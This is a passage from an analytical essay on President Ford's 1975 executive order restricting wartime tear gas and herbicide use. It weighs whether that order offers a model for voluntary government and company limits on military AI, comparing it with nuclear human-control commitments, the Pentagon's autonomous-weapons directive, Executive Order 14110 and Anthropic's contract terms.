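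Joseph Benkert, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate Armed Services Committee at that hearing, on 27 September 2006, that the order "remains in effect", that no one had modified it, and that any use had to comply with both the order and the convention. He said that together they constrained the use of tear gas in offensive operations. Some later accounts misdate his testimony to April 2007 and mischaracterize it as a loosening of the order.

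Benkert described one way the rule could come to cover fewer situations without any change to its text. The President had to approve use in war, but the Secretary of Defense could authorise use in peacetime, and commanders already had some of that authority, for instance to control riots at American bases or evacuate civilians. The Pentagon was reviewing these arrangements because troops might do peacekeeping, police work and ordinary fighting in the same theatre. It would judge each request by the unit's mission. If it classed a patrol's police work as something other than war, the patrol might not need the President's approval, even in a country where other American units were fighting.

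The order is still in force as of December 2026. No President appears to have amended or revoked it, and no rule change or new wartime approval seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026.

### The American reading and its critics

The United States and its critics disagree most sharply about human shields. Kastan considers a case based on the 2003 battle for Basra, in which Iraqi fighters hide among civilians who cannot leave the city. Britain's position would rule out tear gas. Kastan doubts that Ford's exception for civilians used to "mask or screen attacks" would allow it, because the Iraqis are defending the city and the Americans are attacking it. He concludes that the convention would probably forbid the gas even on the American reading.

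Matt Montazzoli reaches a different answer in *Clearing the Fog of War Surrounding Battlefield Use of Tear Gas* (Just Security, 2021). He imagines an American unit attacking a fortified building in which civilians screen enemy fighters. He argues that its commander could lawfully use gas if she had the necessary authority and her purpose was to save the civilians' lives by separating them from the fighters. She could then shoot fighters exposed by the gas, but could not use the civilians as a pretext for gaining that advantage.

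They disagree because Kastan asks whether the operation is defensive, while Montazzoli asks whether the gas has a protective purpose. Montazzoli's test allows much more use in cities. That is hard to reconcile with Iklé's 1974 statement to the Senate, which listed support for an assault on a built-up area among the prohibited uses. Montazzoli himself sees little to stop such uses from becoming routine. He also warns commanders that many allies would reject the legal argument and that press coverage would almost certainly be hostile.

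There is a humanitarian case for the American position. Kastan cites estimates that tear gas kills about 0.5% of the people it affects, against roughly 20% for artillery. Using gas instead of shelling a building could therefore save many of the civilians inside. But gas may save far fewer lives if troops use it to drive fighters into the open and then shoot them, as they often did in Vietnam.

Critics also argue that tear gas leads to worse weapons, and Kastan quotes a claim that every confirmed case of lethal chemical warfare began with tear gas. Even if true, that does not show how often tear gas leads to lethal gas, and it did not do so in Vietnam. Defenders of the American position reply that soldiers can easily tell tear gas from deadlier agents and that defensive uses are the least likely to escalate. These defenders are too confident, because troops who see a gas cloud in battle have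 only seconds to react.

The American legal position is fairly weak. The convention forbids reservations to its articles, as Arms Control Law points out, so the Senate could not exempt the United States from the ban by attaching a condition. The United States therefore has to argue that its excepted uses are not methods of warfare. According to the Arms Control Association, no other member of the convention had formally challenged the American exception when Congress was debating Ensign's amendment. Other governments may have kept quiet because American troops were hardly using the exception.

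### From limit to shield

Ford's order began by limiting American forces, but since the 1990s it has also helped to preserve uses that a stricter reading of the Chemical Weapons Convention would forbid. Clinton was ready to give up two of those uses until the Senate barred changes to the order, and Congress endorsed the listed uses again in 2006. By 2015, Montazzoli writes, formal American guidance treated defensive use of riot control agents as lawful even where fighters and civilians were mixed together. The government had moved from Clinton's reading back towards Ford's text.

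This protection matters mainly in American politics, because an executive order cannot release the United States from a treaty. The Senate, not Ford, made the order hard to change. The order still forbids most offensive uses. It has preserved a legal claim to use gas in war to rescue an airman or to separate human shields from fighters, but there is no well-documented case since 1997 of American forces doing either.

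### How much difference the order made

The order probably made little difference to herbicide use. American commanders had stopped spraying before Ford acted, and there was much less forest to strip in their later wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Agent Orange had also become notorious, so any President who resumed spraying would have faced strong opposition even without the order. The order may still have discouraged officials from proposing herbicide use, but there is no known proposal that it blocked.

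The evidence that the order restrained American forces is better for tear gas than for herbicides. Rumsfeld and Ensign complained about the restrictions, and they probably wouldn't have if the restrictions had made no practical difference. Kastan notes that most weapons need only a legal review before troops may use them, so a weapon that needs the President's approval for use in battle is very unusual. Having to ask can deter a commander even when the President would probably agree.

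The order's effect is difficult to separate from that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applied throughout the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Before the convention took effect in 1997, the order was largely the only restraint, but the United States fought few long ground wars in those years. In the *Mayaguez* crisis, the best-documented case from that period, the order led officials to prepare a legal justification and some hurried paperwork, but it did not prevent the use of riot control gas.

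The military also had its own reasons for restraint. Benkert and General Otis Mannon told the Senate Armed Services Committee that they would not want hostile forces to use riot control agents against Americans. Senator Daniel Akaka argued that the policy and the convention helped protect American troops from chemical attack. Given these concerns, the military might have used little tear gas even under a looser rule. The order probably reduced its use somewhat further, mostly by discouraging requests in marginal cases.

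## Does the order offer a model for voluntary limits on AI?

Ford's order is a fair model for a government that wants to limit how its own forces use AI. The order did not restrict research, production or stockpiling, so it is a poor model for slowing AI development. It also offers little to AI companies, because they don't command armed forces.

No one writing on AI policy appears to have cited the order as a precedent. The ethicist Wendell Wallach came closest in *Terminating the Terminator* (2013), which does not mention Ford but calls on President Barack Obama to sign an executive order declaring that a deliberate attack by fully autonomous weapons violates the law of war. Wallach expected NATO to follow soon and thought this could lead to an international agreement.

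Wallach wanted Obama to declare that the law already prohibited machines from picking targets and attacking them, whereas Ford denied that the law prohibited what he was giving up. Wallach considered such attacks wrong in themselves, because machines cannot weigh civilian lives against military gain and nobody can hold them responsible. A legal declaration would apply to every country, while Ford's policy left other countries free to use the weapons he renounced. But it is a much bigger concession for a defence ministry, which would have to accept that weapons it might want later are unlawful. Ford avoided conceding that the United States had used unlawful weapons in Vietnam.

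### From tear gas to AI

An advocate of voluntary limits on AI could argue from Ford's example that a government can restrain itself before a treaty obliges it to, forbid particular uses of a technology while allowing the rest, and reserve any exceptions for its highest authority. The advocate could add that these limits then make agreement with other countries easier.

Ford issued the order without accepting a legal duty, but the Geneva Protocol had already existed for almost fifty years, and a Senate committee had offered its consent to joining it in return for the order's limits. A President who limited autonomous weapons today would have no comparable treaty to join and no such offer from a Senate committee.

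The lack of legal force is less of a weakness than it sounds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity to the present and concluded that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding treaties when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement.

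Scharre and Lamberth think armies keep to a limit mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Ford's order fits this account, since he renounced only first use and kept the right to retaliate. The same threat would work less well for AI, because a missile guided by AI may look just like one without it, while troops can usually tell when someone has gassed them. Inspections would not solve this problem either, because a government could restore a banned function with a software update after the inspectors left.

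The history of weapons limits suggests that restricting only some uses works less well than a complete ban. Complete bans, such as those on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, have mostly held. Rules that allowed a weapon only in some circumstances, such as those for submarines and bombers, failed when states at war used the weapons against forbidden targets. Ford's order is also a conditional rule, and officials stretched its rescue exception within five weeks. American forces have rarely used tear gas in war since then, but this is probably more because it has little military use than because of how Ford's order was written.

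Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas", and compare such a rule to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Any workable limit therefore has to cover particular uses of AI, and the best choice is probably a narrow use that a government can ban completely. For example, Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones could ban all small armed drones, because outsiders can see a drone's size but not its software.

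Ford could reserve approval for the President because requests to use tear gas would be rare. An army with thousands of autonomous drones could not ask the President before each attack, and such weapons are built partly to act faster than people can. The President would have to approve whole types of weapon or operation beforehand, as Ford did with tear gas for the evacuation of South Vietnam. That would give him little control over any particular attack.

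The claim that restraint makes agreement easier has some support. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, examined three cases, which did not include Ford's order: Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear tests, the presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991, and Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons. It concluded that such steps can draw a response from rivals or form the basis of a formal agreement, though sometimes only after a long delay. A state that wants rivals to reciprocate should choose measures that are hard to reverse and involve enough sacrifice to show that it is serious. If it wants a new agreement, it should also clearly define the scope of its measures and link them to wider negotiations. Bidgood and Revill treat these findings as hypotheses because they rest on only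 three American and Soviet cases.

By these standards, Ford's order was well suited to persuading the Senate but a poor way to persuade rivals. He tied it to two treaties and described its scope in some detail. But the uses he gave up had modest military value, a later president could reverse the order, and he asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return.

The Senate protected Ford's exceptions from change when the Chemical Weapons Convention seemed to require stricter limits. Generous exceptions in a similar order on AI could likewise hinder a stricter treaty.

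### Military value and civilian uses

The main objection to the analogy is that AI is worth far more to an army than tear gas. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it. They point out that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet states have given up chemical weapons more readily because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective. Ford was giving up a gas that a good mask largely defeats. AI can help an army find targets, maintain equipment and make decisions faster, and American forces already rely on it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran.

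AI also has many civilian uses. These spread the technology widely, so a limit would work only if many countries cooperated, and they make it harder to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

A defender of the analogy can reply that Ford limited only certain uses of the technology, since American police could still use tear gas and farmers could still use weedkiller. Scharre and Lamberth's account of industrial technology supports this reply. States banned exploding bullets without giving up civilian chemistry. Their limits on submarines and bombers failed because of how those weapons worked in war, not because engines had civilian uses.

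This answers the point about civilian uses well, but it is weak on the point about military value. A government can separate military from civilian uses quite easily and still refuse to give up the military ones. Ford's example therefore helps most with uses of AI that a government has its own reasons to avoid.

### Current limits on AI

The table compares Ford's order with several current or former limits on AI, not all of which are voluntary in the same sense. Executive Order 14110, for example, also placed duties on private companies.

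| Limit | What it restricts | Who can change it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's order, 1975 | Wartime use of tear gas and herbicides | The President, though the Senate has tried to prevent it | In force |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2022 | The role of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons | The President | Reaffirmed in May 2026 |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 | Design, review and use of such weapons | The Defense Department | In force, with a rewrite apparently overdue |
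| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Federal use of AI, and reporting by developers | The President | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Anthropic's contract terms | Military customers' use of its models | Anthropic and the customer | Rejected by the Pentagon in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's pause commitments | Development of its own models | Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |

The commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control is the closest parallel to Ford's order. In an August 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. No treaty required this commitment, which the Biden administration repeated in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use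 nuclear weapons. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes this as an echo of the 2022 paper. National policy thus came before a joint position with a rival, as the argument from Ford's example predicts, but this does not prove that the policy caused the agreement.

The commitment has also continued under a president from the other party. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Trump administration reaffirmed it in May 2026, and Congress had already adopted a version in the 2025 defence act.

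The joint statement with China is narrower than the 2022 paper. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the information behind that decision. A leader who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an incoming attack would arguably comply with it. Nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions or rules for applying the principle, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports that even the meaning of "human control" is not very clear.

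*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends self-imposed limits, partly because governments would find an international agreement on AI hard to verify. A government gains from keeping a machine from launching its own missiles whatever its rivals do, so it has a reason to keep that limit even if it cannot check whether they do the same. But this also means that the commitment gives up little that a government would want.

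#### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), does not ban any type of weapon. It updated a 2012 policy and requires designs that let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department had believed the 2012 version banned autonomous weapons.

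A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". This term usually means that a person must select and authorise each target, but the directive's wording on human judgment requires less.

Like Ford's order, the directive sends difficult cases to senior officials. Highly autonomous weapons that can kill must generally pass a special review. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need, so the final decision need not reach the President. Breaking Defense reported that in 2019, seven years after the policy began, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or the department had waived the requirement. In one respect, Congress now has more oversight of these weapons than Ford's order gives it over tear gas. According to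 AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive, with its reasons and expected duration.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. They have not promised to wait for competitors to go first, whereas Ford renounced most first uses of tear gas in war. Ford's rule also depended on an enemy's use of a weapon, which troops can see in battle. A rule triggered by a competitor's development of such weapons would depend on intelligence about secret programmes, and a mistaken report could set off an arms race.

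The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Defense Department to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No revised text appears to be public as of early December. The department is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the deadlines that followed.

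Congress may make some of the limits harder to reverse. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act that would write the human-judgment requirement into law. Operators would need ways to intervene or stop a weapon, and the armed forces would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

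The Senate draft would improve on Ford's order, which requires no records. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was not especially worried about a new directive, because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still saw a chance for Congress to put human decisions about the use of force into law. Even a perfectly reliable weapon, however, may be one that a government should not use.

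#### A revoked order

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) shows how quickly a successor can undo an executive order. The order gave instructions to more than twenty federal agencies and required developers of certain powerful AI models to report to the government, as Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* explains. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, in January 2025. He then told officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

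Ford and Biden both used executive orders, so the legal form cannot explain why Ford's has lasted more than fifty years. Ford had made a bargain with the Senate, which later defended the result, and few officers badly wanted the uses he had given up. Biden had no such bargain, and the Trump administration saw regulation as a handicap in a race with China. Even so, Trump returned to part of the same problem in June 2026, when he ordered a system through which developers can voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release.

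### Companies and limits on development

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded to use it for "all lawful purposes" and, when Anthropic refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

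Like Ford's order, these terms limited particular uses, but Ford was restricting forces under his own command, while Anthropic was restricting a customer that could go elsewhere. OpenAI reached a replacement deal with the Pentagon on the day the government blacklisted Anthropic, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A company can refuse to take part in a use it considers wrong, but its refusal will not prevent that use if a rival supplies a similar model.

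Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's refusal as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That somewhat overstates the case, because a government can reasonably object to a supplier setting military policy and still set its own limits. But the argument that elected officials should decide is much more persuasive if they then adopt such limits.

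Anthropic had accepted a different kind of restraint, promising to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped these unilateral commitments in February 2026, and critics cited that decision in a public statement that November, according to The Next Web's report *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

Ford's order offers almost no guidance on voluntary pauses in AI development. The United States could renounce tear gas in battle and keep its stocks, factories and trained troops, so it risked little if an enemy did not do the same. A company that stops developing AI gives up the capability, and may lose customers, staff and influence while its rivals continue. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is a closer precedent because he gave up the weapons themselves. But those weapons had doubtful military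 value, while an AI company would be pausing the work its business depends on.
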